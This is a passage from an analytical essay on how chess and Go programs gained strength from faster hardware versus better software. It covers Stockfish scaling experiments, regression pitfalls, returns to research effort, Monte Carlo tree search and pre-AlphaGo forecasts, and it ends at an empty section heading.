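The decline has continued since. In the five-second games reported in *Useful data*, a 20% difference in thinking time was worth 38 points to Stockfish 7 and about 25 to Stockfish 15. The most precise recent measurement comes from a test with a different purpose, in which Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14 with various handicaps, in matches of more than 70,000 games. When Stockfish 17 had 60 seconds plus 0.6 a move, doubling Stockfish 14's time from 240 to 480 seconds, along with its increment, cut its deficit from 88 points to 46, a gain of 42. Those games started from unbalanced openings.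 From balanced openings, which lead to far more draws, the same doubling was worth only 12 points.

Extra processors add somewhat less strength than extra time, because processors working in parallel duplicate some of the search. In an older test, a version of Stockfish gained 179 points from using eight threads and 218 points from having eight times as long to think.

Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, claims that top engines now gain almost nothing from doubled speed. Another poster replied that, if so, one could halve the time repeatedly without loss. That doesn't follow, because a doubling can be worthless at long thinking times and valuable at short ones. Neither poster offered measurements. Stockfish 14's gain of 12 points in games from balanced openings is fairly close to Blass's claim, but its gain of 42 points in games from unbalanced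 openings is not.

The gain from extra computing also depends on the game length that developers tune for. They test most changes in very short games, and some of those changes do harm in long ones. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20250513-1832* (2025), from a site that tests development versions of Stockfish, records that a developer withdrew one such change because its benefit did not seem to last with more time. Three months later, according to NCM's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1730* (2025), another developer removed search settings tuned on short games to regain strength in very long ones.

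### Plateau or power law

Thompson and others described Belle's gains as flattening out. In a comment on Hippke's post, the writer Gwern Branwen called such descriptions suspicious and suggested that practitioners "mistake a log or powerlaw for 'flattening out'". A logarithmic curve appears to level off when plotted against raw computing power, but each doubling of that power still adds the same number of rating points. Anyone who mistook the curve for a plateau would give up on extra computing too early.

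If chess strength grew with the logarithm of computing power, each doubling would add the same number of points. Houdini's gain per doubling fell from 303 points to 68, so a plain logarithm is wrong for this engine. Belle's 20-game matches can't settle whether strength grows this way.

A power law can describe an approach to a ceiling. Each doubling of the number of nodes, N, closes the same fraction of the remaining distance, so each gain is a fixed fraction of the one before. Starting with a gain of 303 points and cutting it by 12% at every doubling reproduces all 13 of Laskos's results to within 13 points. Equivalently, the distance to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to N^(−0.18).

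Gwern's objection is partly right. A power law fits the series well but a logarithm does not, and the series shows no plateau. At the last step, the copy with twice the nodes still scored about 60%.

The difficulty is that other curves fit nearly as well and imply very different futures. Laskos used

gain = 323 / (1 + 0.060 × n^1.59)

where n counts the doublings from 2,000 nodes. He added up all the gains from the sixteenth doubling onwards, roughly Houdini's level on CCRL's list at 40 moves in 40 minutes, and got 1,700 points. That put a perfect engine at 4870 on the CCRL scale. The 12% rule leaves only about 400 points from the same place. In a thread about the engine Komodo, *Doubling of time control*, Laskos's estimate was that further doublings would stop helping at 3700 to 3800. Thirteen doublings are enough to show that returns diminish, but they say very little about where the ceiling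 is.

### Why the ratings still rose in a straight line

When computing power grows exponentially, the number of doublings per decade stays the same. If each doubling adds less strength than the last, faster hardware alone should make ratings rise more and more slowly, but growth in the top SSDF ratings didn't slow for more than twenty years.

The self-play experiments measure how one program improves with more computing power, while the rating lists track the best program available and so also include gains from new programs that play better with the same computing power. As an illustration, suppose that computing power doubles every two years and that an engine starting at a million nodes per move gains as much from each doubling as Houdini did, with later gains taken from Laskos's formula. Five doublings would add about 380 points in the first decade, and five more would add about 250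 in the second. Ratings would still rise by 500 points in each decade if better programs contributed 120 points in the first and 250 in the second.

New programs keep getting stronger with the same amount of computing. The announcements of Stockfish 17, 18 and 19 report gains of up to 46, 46 and 44 points over the previous version. These gains need not shrink with more time per game. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 8 was 96 points better than Stockfish 7 in ten-second games and 100 points better in sixty-second games. Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17 to match it in the short games, and about 16 times as long in the longer ones.

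A gain per doubling of computing power taken from historical ratings measures something different from a self-play test, because the programs also improved over the years the ratings cover. The regression by Thompson, Ge and Manso gives 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, or about 73 points per doubling.

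## How much of the chess gain came from better programs

In a regression by Thompson and colleagues, variation in computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess performance, which leaves 12% for other causes such as better algorithms. In tests of old and new programs on equal hardware, better programs account for much more of the gain, between a third and three-quarters. The results conflict mainly because computing power and programs improved together, and the regression can't separate their effects.

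### What the 88% measures

The regression covers 31 programs and relates each one's rating to the number of positions it examined per second. The fitted line is

rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

The 88% is the line's R², which measures how closely the 31 ratings follow the line. It isn't the share of the rating points that came from computers, because programmers were also improving the programs over the same years.

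If computing power grew at a perfectly steady rate, different combinations of faster computers and better programs could produce the same line and the same R². Computing power in chess grew by 38% a year, so a tenfold increase took about seven years. If faster computers caused all the improvement, the line would rise by 242 points per tenfold increase. It would rise by the same amount if a tenfold increase was worth only 121 points and better programs added 17 points a year, because the programs would add the other 121 points over seven years. The line would also be the same if faster computers added nothing and better programs added 34 points a year.

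Real growth was less steady than that, and a statistician could in principle use the irregularities to separate the two causes, but there is very little irregularity to use. In Thompson and colleagues' 43 observations of computing power, the year alone accounts for 88% of the variation. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that if two causes have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample for telling them apart shrinks to 1 − ρ² of its size. With ρ² at 0.88, the 31 programs give an effective sample of about four.

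Counting positions per second also mixes software gains with hardware gains. If a programmer rewrites an engine so that it examines twice as many positions on the same computer, the improvement comes from software but appears in the regression as computing power. Thompson and colleagues partly concede the overlap when they credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

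They also ran the regression on changes in rating and computing power instead of their levels, which removes a shared upward trend. The estimated effect of a tenfold increase in computing power fell from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55, so it is no longer significant at the 5% level. R² fell to 0.03. But the typical scatter around this second line is 1,767 points, almost as much as the rise from Bernstein's program to Deep Blue, so the test is too noisy to be conclusive.

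Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on evidence other than these statistics. They cite experiments in which engineers gave the same program more computing power, and the hundreds of millions of dollars that organisations in their five fields spent on larger machines. This is good evidence that computing power makes programs stronger, but it doesn't show that computing power accounts for the full 242 points.

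Tests of a fixed program give a more direct estimate because they measure the rating gain from each doubling of computing power. At 38% growth a year, computing power doubles about every two years. Belle's gain of roughly 90 points per doubling would then add 42 points a year, more than the entire average rise of 37.6 points a year. Stockfish 14's gain of 42 points per doubling would add about 20 points a year, just over half of that rise. Hardware probably accounted for most of the improvement in the early decades, when each doubling added more points, and for a smaller share later.

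### A power law in another unit

Thompson and colleagues also conclude from the same line that computing power has to grow exponentially to produce a linear improvement in chess. Economists usually assume a power law between inputs and outputs, in which multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor.

The contrast depends on measuring the output in Elo points. A gain of 242 points multiplies the odds by 10^(242/400), which is 10^0.605, or about 4. Every tenfold increase in computing power C therefore quadruples the odds against a fixed opponent:

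odds ∝ C^0.605

This is a power law with an exponent of about 0.6, and it describes the same line. Doubling the computing power raises the odds by 52%, so it takes about 3.1 times the computing power to double them.

The paper fits a power law to chess using the Elo rating itself as the output, and gets an exponent of 0.05. It then compares the low exponents in its five fields with estimates of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital on national output. This comparison means little for chess, because the Elo scale has no natural zero. For a program rated 2000, the slope of 242 points per tenfold increase corresponds to an exponent of about 0.05. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would lower the exponent to 0.035, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 0.105. The exponent of 0.6 for the odds would stay the same.

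### Old programs and new ones on equal hardware

Grace looked at six fields of computing, including chess and Go, and found software gains roughly 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains. This means software contributed roughly a third to a half of the total gain.

Grace calls the evidence for chess very noisy but consistent with about half of the progress coming from hardware. On CCRL's constant hardware, the best engine of 2013 was rated 256 points above Rybka 1.1, the best of 2006, when both used the same number of processors. That is 37 points a year from software alone, but nearly all of the gain came in a single jump, so Grace doesn't extend the rate to other periods.

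Her estimate of the hardware gain is just as rough. She divides up the 120 points that the SSDF's new computers added in 2008. Comparisons on CCRL's list suggest that the extra cores were worth 60 to 120 points and the 64-bit operating system about 30. This leaves 0 to 30 points for doubling the processor speed, whereas forum users usually put a doubling at 60.

Grace also criticises an argument by Levy and Newborn that has the same flaw as the regression. They noticed that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about 200 points for each extra ply that faster hardware allowed, and took this as support for the estimate that a ply is worth 200 points. Grace points out that this would mean eleven years of work on the programs added almost nothing to their ratings.

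Running a modern program on an old computer shows most clearly how much better programming achieves. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated the result by simulation. (A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but the available programs are not good enough.) He limited the number of nodes that Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine, could examine, and played about 10,000 matches against slower copies of it and against older engines. He then worked out which year's computers could handle each node count. By his estimate, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a single 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994. Deep Blue, three years later, used 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips. Thompson and colleagues cite this result in the same paper in which they leave 12% to other causes.

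Hippke redid the estimate in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using Stockfish speeds that others had measured on old computers. The new date was 1997, but the desktop programs actually available didn't reach that level until about 2006. Ten years of better programs (2006 to 2016) therefore added as much playing strength as nine years of better computers (1997 to 2006). By this estimate, the yearly gain from software was about 90% of the yearly gain from hardware, near the top of Grace's range.

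The new date of 1997 may be too late. In the revised series, Stockfish 8 reaches 2850 at around 80,000 nodes per move. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 nodes a second, so it would need about 13 seconds per move, while a championship game allows about three minutes. The 1997 date seems to fit only if the engine moves much faster than tournament pace. At tournament pace, an older computer would be enough to reach 2850, and the software gain would be larger.

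The regression line also badly underestimates the strength of a modern program on a slow machine like the Pentium. At 6,200 positions a second, it predicts a rating of about 2000, some 850 points below what Stockfish 8 achieves at that speed with 13 seconds a move. The line's typical error for the programs in the sample is only 180 points.

Hippke's results warrant caution for two reasons. He kept memory constant, although old computers had far less, and his ratings come from games between engines, so how they compare with Kasparov's is uncertain. Neither problem seems large enough to bring the software gain down to 12%.

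### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Hippke also tried the opposite experiment, running an old engine on a new computer. He began with Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, but Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so he couldn't calculate a finite rating gap. He then chose a closer pair, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021, and reported the results in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021).

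Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. In the eight years between the two versions, good processors costing under $1,000 became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish, going from 10 million nodes a second to 78 million. When Hippke gave Stockfish 3 that eightfold increase, it gained 189 rating points.

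Hippke compared those 189 points with two measurements of the gap between the versions. The gap was 379 points on CCRL's list, where Stockfish plays many different engines, but 631 points in the Stockfish project's own tests, where versions of Stockfish play each other. Since 189 is 50% of 379 and 30% of 631, he concluded that computing power explains 30–50% of the progress and better algorithms the other 50–70%.

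This treats the ratio between the hardware and software gains as a share of the total gain. Both rating gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they measure only the software gain. The 189 points from hardware are in addition to them. On CCRL's figures, moving from Stockfish 3 on the 2013 computer to Stockfish 13 on the 2021 computer would add 189 + 379 = 568 points, a third of them from hardware. On the project's own figures, the total is 820 points, with 23% from hardware.

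Comparing the gains in computing power instead of rating points gives a similar answer. The better program was equivalent to a 32-fold increase in computing power, or five doublings, and the better computer was equivalent to an 8-fold increase, or three doublings. Hardware therefore supplied three of the eight doublings, or 38%.

| Comparison | Software gain relative to hardware gain | Software share of the total |
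|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, if R² were a share | 14% | 12% |
| Grace, six fields | 50–100% | 33–50% |
| Stockfish 8 on a 1997 computer | 90% | 47% |
| Stockfish 3 and 13, by computing power | 167% | 63% |
| Stockfish 3 and 13, by CCRL ratings | 201% | 67% |
| Stockfish 3 and 13, by the project's own tests | 334% | 77% |

The last row is the least reliable. Tests between versions of the same engine inflate the gap, here by about two-thirds compared with CCRL. One likely reason is that developers keep changes that beat the previous version, and some of those changes help less against other opponents. Even CCRL's figure looks too high given Hippke's own games, in which Stockfish 3 gained an average of 63 points from each of three doublings. If the next two doublings each added no more than that, all five closed a gap of at most 315 points.

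Hippke's games lasted 30 seconds or less, and he assumed without testing that longer games would give the same result. His eightfold hardware gain also counts all of a processor's cores, but extra cores add less strength than an equal increase in speed. Correcting for this would lower the hardware share slightly further.

In the table, software's share appears larger in 2013–2021 than in earlier decades, which is consistent with the falling gain per doubling. Stockfish improved unusually quickly in this period, so software's share may be higher for Stockfish than for chess engines in general.

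### Programs that suit bigger computers

Developers design each chess program for the computers of its day, so a comparison on modern hardware favours the modern program. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano therefore divided progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate them, and his question prompted Hippke's later experiments.

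His design needed two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter finds out how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. This measures how much better the new program is at the task the old one was built for, though it may understate what programmers could have achieved, because few people still work on engines for slow machines. In the second, the new engine runs on its own hardware, and the experimenter finds out how much computing power the old engine needs to match it. This figure includes adaptation to newer hardware as well as general improvement. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine wins with 1% of the old hardware's computing power, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware's. The new program would be 100 times more efficient by the first measure and 10,000 times by the second.

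Adaptation also makes it impossible to divide the rating gain in a unique way. Suppose two programs and two computers gave these ratings, which are invented for illustration:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2500 | 3000 |
| New program | 2900 | 3500 |

The new computer and the new program together add 1,000 points. If the computer is upgraded first, it adds 500 points and the program then adds 500. If the program is upgraded first, it adds 400 points and the computer then adds 600. The 100-point difference arises only when the new program runs on the new computer, so it can't be credited to either upgrade alone.

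Nobody seems to have published all four results for one pair of engines from the 1990s and the 2020s. Hippke's two experiments cover both directions, but they use different engines and cover different periods, so the difference between their results can't be taken as a measure of adaptation.

Other evidence also suggests that adaptation matters. In the tests of Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14, the newer version's advantage was equivalent to about 2.6 doublings of thinking time in short games and 4 in longer ones. Hippke also found that Stockfish 8's advantage over older programs shrank at the slow speeds of 386-era computers. Leela, the neural-network engine, depends even more on modern machines. On a 200 MHz Pentium it would reach a rating of about 3000, which Stockfish 8 would reach with half the computing power.

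### Automated testing and the neural evaluation

Much of Stockfish's improvement comes from a great many small tests. A developer proposes a change, and a platform called Fishtest plays the changed version against the current one on many computers at once. The project keeps the change if the results show it helps. This takes a lot of computing because a typical improvement is only a few rating points.

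The largest single advance was a new evaluation function in 2020. Until then, Stockfish had judged positions by rules that people wrote and adjusted. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), which used Stockfish 8 as a benchmark for human moves, lists some of the factors in those rules: piece and pawn counts, pawn structure, piece mobility and king safety. Stockfish 12 replaced most of these rules with NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". A move changes only one or a few pieces, so the engine can update its previous calculation instead of evaluating the whole board again. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

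This gain is hard to attribute to software alone. Blass (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, points out that Stockfish, unlike Leela, doesn't use a graphics card. But Thorsten Czub replied in the same forum thread that chess programmers adopted neural networks because Leela had succeeded on graphics cards, so new hardware had opened the way for the idea. John Kominek added that the Stockfish team develops on what is effectively a supercomputer cluster, and that the engine wouldn't exist in its present form if its developers had only had iPhones. In his view, nobody can fully separate the effects of hardware and software.

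NNUE also depends on training compute, the computation used to produce the network. A match on equal hardware accounts only for computing power used during play, so the whole benefit of training appears as a software gain. Stockfish 13 uses NNUE, unlike Stockfish 3, so part of the 32-fold saving in Hippke's experiment came from computing done in training. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge gained through training if producing it took more computing than the old engine's developers could have afforded, or at least to measure its effect separately.

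### Returns to research effort

Another way to study software progress is to ask how much research it takes. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho applied a standard model from economics to Stockfish. Let A be the program's efficiency, meaning how much it achieves with a given amount of computing, and let I be the research effort. The model is

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The exponent λ measures how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress, β measures how much harder progress becomes as the program improves, and θ is a constant. The ratio r = λ/β gives the returns to research effort. If effort keeps growing at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at r times that rate. With r = 0.5, for example, effort growing by 10% a year would support efficiency growth of 5% a year.

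They measured I by the number of tests Fishtest completed each day. To measure A, they converted 255 measurements of Stockfish's rating gains into equivalent increases in computing power, counting every 99 points as a doubling. Stockfish's progress and the number of tests did not rise together as closely as ratings and computing power did in the longer chess record, so the data give some information about both exponents. The estimates are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, which gives an r of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% range of about 0.53 to 1.12.

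A simpler method divides the annual growth in efficiency (55%) by the annual growth in testing (23%), which gives a return of 2.4. It works only when both have settled into steady growth. If the number of tests had stayed constant, Stockfish would still have improved, and this method would have given an infinite return.

The standard error of 0.15 doesn't cover doubts about the measurements themselves. In this model, r is inversely proportional to the number of rating points per doubling of efficiency. The figure of 99 is typical of very short games, and using 70 instead would raise r to about 1.17. But Stockfish's own tests inflate its rating gains, and scaling them down by the ratio between the 631-point and 379-point gaps would reduce r to about 0.5. Making both corrections would give 0.7, though the rating gain from speed also comes from games between copies of Stockfish and may need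 a similar reduction.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because people may run more tests when Stockfish is improving quickly and new ideas look promising. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho do not correct for this. They also found that the 2020 jump from NNUE was unusual even under a model that allows sudden advances.

The value of r matters for predicting AI progress. If AI systems did all the work of improving their own software on a fixed stock of computers, each improvement would increase the research effort available for the next one. Progress would keep accelerating if r were above 1 and gradually slow down if it were below 1. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary from Epoch AI, the research institute behind the estimate, calls the Stockfish result weak evidence against acceleration, because the estimate is slightly below 1 but doesn't rule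 out a higher value.

Epoch AI also warns that software progress may depend on better hardware, because researchers need computers for their experiments. In the Stockfish data, for example, research effort is measured by the number of tests, and each test consists of games played by computers. With a fixed stock of computers, the project could have run more tests only by using less computing time on each, for instance by playing fewer or faster games.

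## Go programs before AlphaGo

Faster computers always made chess programs stronger, even if each doubling added less than the one before. In Go, faster computers hardly helped for several years, until programmers found a kind of search that could use the extra speed.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19×19 points. Stones never move, but a player captures enemy stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more territory at the end wins. Developers also test programs on a 9×9 board, where games are much shorter.

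### Ranks, stones and Elo

Go players traditionally measure strength in ranks. Beginners start at about 30 kyu and improve toward 1 kyu, then move up from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. Among amateurs, one rank is worth one handicap stone. A 2-kyu player is four ranks below a 3-dan player, so the weaker player places four stones on the board before the stronger one moves.

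Until 2015 programs were too weak to play professionals on equal terms on the full board, so much of the record consists of handicap games. Nick Wedd, who collects public games between leading programs and people, needed a common scale to plot them. His page, computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, lists five assumptions:

- One stone means the same at every level of strength.
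- One amateur rank equals one handicap stone.
- One professional rank equals a third of a stone.
- A professional 1 dan equals an amateur 6⅓ dan, which makes a professional 9 dan equal to an amateur 9 dan.
- A handicap of n stones is really worth n − ½ stones.

At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese insei (trainee professionals) each gave 11 stones to Handtalk, then the world's leading program. Wedd counts the insei as amateur 6 dan. Subtracting 10½ stones from 6 dan gives a level between 5 and 6 kyu. Handtalk won two of the three games, so it was probably at about that level or slightly above it.

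The method is rough because, as Wedd warns, national and online ranking systems differ considerably, and the programs ran on hardware ranging from a two-core laptop to AlphaGo's 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips.

Converting ranks into Elo ratings adds another uncertainty. Thompson and colleagues worked out each program's rank from its opponents and handicaps, then applied the European Go Federation's conversion. But the number of Elo points in one dan varies with the players' rank. *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, a post on the TalkChess forum, plots this relationship. A program that rose steadily in rank may therefore not have gained Elo points at a steady rate.

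### The record up to 2014

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that programs were better than human beginners by 1987, although this date relies on informed guesses because early programs rarely played in human tournaments.

The best early record of progress in Go programs comes from the Ing Cup, a computer Go tournament that ran until 2000. The winning program played handicap games against insei (trainee professionals) of about 6 dan, with larger prizes for winning at smaller handicaps. In her 2013 report, Grace estimates that programs improved by slightly under one stone a year, but unevenly. The smallest winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change over another three years. The rules added to the unevenness because progress could only register in two-stone steps.

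Later programs earned ranks by playing people on KGS, an internet Go server. Zen19, a version of the program Zen, gained close to one dan a year there from 2009 to 2013. Handicap games against professionals provide a check on that rate. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) lists the wins from 2008 to 2010, and *Computers stopped by Go?* (Rowland, 2014), a short museum post, mentions the one from 2014. The last column applies Wedd's assumptions.

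| Year | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Implied amateur rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Handtalk | Three insei, 6 dan | 11 | 5–6 kyu |
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, professional 8 dan | 9 | 1 kyu |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, professional 4 dan | 7 | 1 dan |
| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, professional 9 dan | 7 | 2–3 dan |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, professional 4 dan | 6 | 2 dan |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, professional 9 dan | 4 | 5–6 dan |

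From 2008 to 2014, the implied rank rose by nearly five stones, or about 0.8 stones a year, which is close to Zen19's rate. The table includes only successes, so the individual ranks are probably a little too high.

Go programs can't have improved much between 1997 and 2006, when the new search method arrived. Before then, the strongest programs had a KGS rank of 6 kyu, according to Gelly and colleagues, and Handtalk had already played at about that level in 1997. This comparison rests on three games and two different ranking systems, so it can't rule out some progress. By early 2011, about five years after the new method, Zen had reached 4 dan, nine ranks above 6 kyu. Grace's average of one stone a year over three decades therefore probably combines a nearly flat stretch with a much faster one.

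Wedd also writes that from about 2000 to 2006 extra processor power had little effect on Go programs. Processors were still doubling in power every two years, and chess programs were using that power to search deeper.

### Why the chess method failed

A Go player has about 200 possible moves per turn, against 37 in chess, and a game lasts about 300 turns instead of 57. Even with ideal alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 14 in Go and 6 in chess, so doubling the computing power adds 0.26 plies of search depth in Go and 0.38 in chess. With the computation a chess engine needs to search 12 plies deep, a Go program could search about 8.

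If that were the only difficulty, faster computers would still have added search depth at about two-thirds of the chess rate. The bigger problem was evaluating positions. A chess program can learn a lot about a position by counting pieces, but in Go, a player who is behind in territory often has a better strategic position to compensate. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, also note that a move's effect may only appear 50 or 100 moves later. After decades of work, the best evaluation functions judged positions no better than a weak amateur, so a program that searched one ply deeper was still choosing among positions it couldn't evaluate reliably.

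Early Go programs relied on human knowledge of the game. Experts sometimes spent years entering thousands of patterns by hand, which the program used to suggest plausible moves. *Learning to Play* (2026) says that most early programs then searched only this short list of moves. A faster processor could match the patterns more quickly, but it couldn't supply missing patterns or correct wrong ones.

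### Monte Carlo tree search

A finished game of Go is easy to score, unlike an unfinished one, so a program using Monte Carlo evaluation plays many games from the current position to the end. It chooses random moves for both sides and rates each possible first move by how often it wins the games that begin with that move. The first Go program to work this way, Gobble, appeared in 1993 and played at about 25 kyu. Researchers treated it as a curiosity, according to *Learning to Play*, and the method advanced little for ten years. In 2003 Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter showed that a Monte Carlo program could play reasonable moves without any evaluation function.

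Random games have a flaw that more computing can't fix. Suppose a move leaves the opponent with ten replies, of which nine lose and one wins. A random opponent finds the winning reply only one time in ten, so the program estimates that the move wins 90% of the time. A million more random games would make this estimate more precise, but a good opponent would still find the winning reply every time.

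In 2006 Rémi Coulom solved this problem in his program Crazy Stone by combining random games with a search tree. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. **Descent.** Starting from the current position, the program picks the highest-scoring move at each position already in its tree.
2. **Roll-out.** When the game reaches a position outside the tree, the program plays random or partly random moves for both sides until the game ends.
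3. **Update.** It adds the result to the record of every position in the tree that the game passed through.
4. **Growth.** It adds the first new position to the tree.

The program MoGo, also from 2006, chose its moves in the first step with a formula called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees":

score = W/n + k × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of simulated games played from the position, n is the number that began with the move in question, and W is how many of those n games the player to move won. The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried, and the constant k sets its size.

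Take a position with three moves after 100 simulated games, and let k be 0.5.

| Move | Games (n) | Wins (W) | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.84 |

Move A has the best win rate, but the program tries C next because ten games are too few to estimate C's win rate reliably. If C loses that game, its score drops to 0.78, just below A's, and the program goes back to A. If C wins, its score rises to 0.87 and the program tries it again. When time runs out, the program ignores the bonus and plays the move with the highest win rate.

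The program uses the same rule to choose the opponent's moves, from the opponent's point of view. In the example with ten replies, the winning reply soon has the best record, so the program sends most of its later games there. Its estimate for the original move then falls from 90% towards zero. Extra simulations therefore correct the estimate as well as make it more precise. Given unlimited time and memory, UCT would find perfect play.

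Programs improved fastest on the small 9×9 board. MoGo entered its first tournaments in July 2006 with a rating of 1650 on the Computer Go Server, where programs play one another, and led the 9×9 list with 1920 by early August (Gelly, Wang and colleagues, *MoGo*, 2006). The traditional programs GnuGo and The Many Faces of Go were rated about 1800. In 2007 MoGo and Crazy Stone reached about 2500, and MoGo reached 2 kyu on KGS on the full board.

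MoGo's method might have competed with traditional programs on the 9×9 board in the 1990s. With ten minutes for a 9×9 game, MoGo in 2007 simulated 300,000 games per move in the opening and 20,000 near the end. If processors double in power every two years, a computer from 1993 would have simulated about 2,300 games per move in the opening and 160 near the end. Gelly and Silver report that MoGo beat GnuGo 69% of the time with 3,000 simulations per move. On the full board, where each simulated game takes much longer, competing probably did require faster computers as well as a new idea.

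### What a doubling was worth

Once Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, testers could measure how much extra computing improved their play. In a 2008 study that Grace cites, each doubling of MoGo's simulations added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. In the middle of the range, a program beat a copy of itself with half the computing about 65% of the time. That Elo gain is close to the 93 points that the chess engine Houdini 3 gained from a doubling at a million nodes per move. Pachi, another Go program, also gained less from each successive doubling, and less still when its developers spread the work over separate machines without fast shared memory.

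When simulated games run in parallel, each starts before the others have finished and can't use their results. Even so, the method could use very large machines. The version of MoGo that beat Zhou Junxun with a seven-stone handicap ran on 800 processors of a Dutch supercomputer.

Better programming also helped at a fixed number of simulations. One addition, RAVE, estimated a move's value from all the simulated games in which it was played later, as well as those that began with it. Together with prior knowledge of which moves looked promising, RAVE raised MoGo's score against GnuGo from 24% to 69% at 3,000 simulations per move, a gain of about 340 points under the Elo formula. Raising the simulations from 3,000 to 10,000 per move added 150 points to MoGo's server rating, or about 86 per doubling, so the programming gain was roughly equal to that from four doublings of simulations.

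The Elo gain from a doubling depends on the program. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports about 200 Elo points per doubling for a later program with a neural network, twice MoGo's figure.

Go programs had more computing power every year, but it could make them stronger only once they had a method that could use it. Grace judged that hardware could account for around half of Go's progress over three decades, but her measurements come from programs of 2008 and 2011 that already used Monte Carlo tree search, so they can't show how much hardware contributed before 2006. Thompson and colleagues estimated a gain of 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, but their regression has a similar problem because it fits one slope to all the years since 1990. Someone who looked only at 2000–2006 would have wrongly concluded that computing power didn't matter in Go.

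### Forecasts about Go

In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years, or even longer, for a computer to beat humans at Go. The program Handtalk was then about 13½ stones below a professional 9 dan, so closing the gap in a hundred years required a gain of only one stone every seven years. Programs in the Ing challenges were already improving by a little under one stone a year, which would have closed the gap in about 15 years, around 2012. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, about four years later than this extrapolation and about eighty years earlier than Hut's hundred-year estimate.

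Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend again in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, says this was off by one year. If programs instead overtook the best humans when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, the prediction was off by two years. Extrapolating from Zen's rank gives a similar date, since a program at 4 dan in 2011 that gained one dan a year would reach 9 dan in 2016.

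Yamashita predicted the date well, but progress didn't follow his trend line. Brundage notes that the highest KGS ranks rose more slowly in the years before AlphaGo, and that anyone repeating the calculation in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date.

Researchers had reasons to expect a slowdown. *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* (2011) argues that tree search without extra Go knowledge would not reach professional level in the foreseeable future, because each gain in strength required too much additional computing. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search* examines positions that many tree-search programs handled badly, including close endgames and races in which each side tries to capture the other's stones first.

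When *Wired* asked Coulom in 2014 how long it would be before a machine won without a handicap, he said maybe ten years, and added that he didn't like making predictions. Crazy Stone had just beaten Yoda with a four-stone handicap, which puts it about 3½ stones behind him. At the rate of progress since 2008, that gap would close in a little over four years, so Coulom's answer implied that progress would slow to less than half that rate. AlphaGo beat a professional, Fan Hui, without a handicap in October 2015.

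As a warning about such predictions, the *Wired* article mentioned that Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had made a similar ten-year prediction in 2007. That period ended in 2017, the year AlphaGo played Ke Jie.

Coulom's answer later became the standard evidence that AlphaGo had surprised the experts. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go, and other specialists had expected faster progress. In early 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, a leading researcher on computer poker, when programs would become superhuman at Go, and Bowling predicted that it would take five years at most. Programs' KGS ranks also began to climb quickly again just before the public learned of AlphaGo's win, as other developers added neural networks to their tree search.

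## How large the AlphaGo jump was and what caused it

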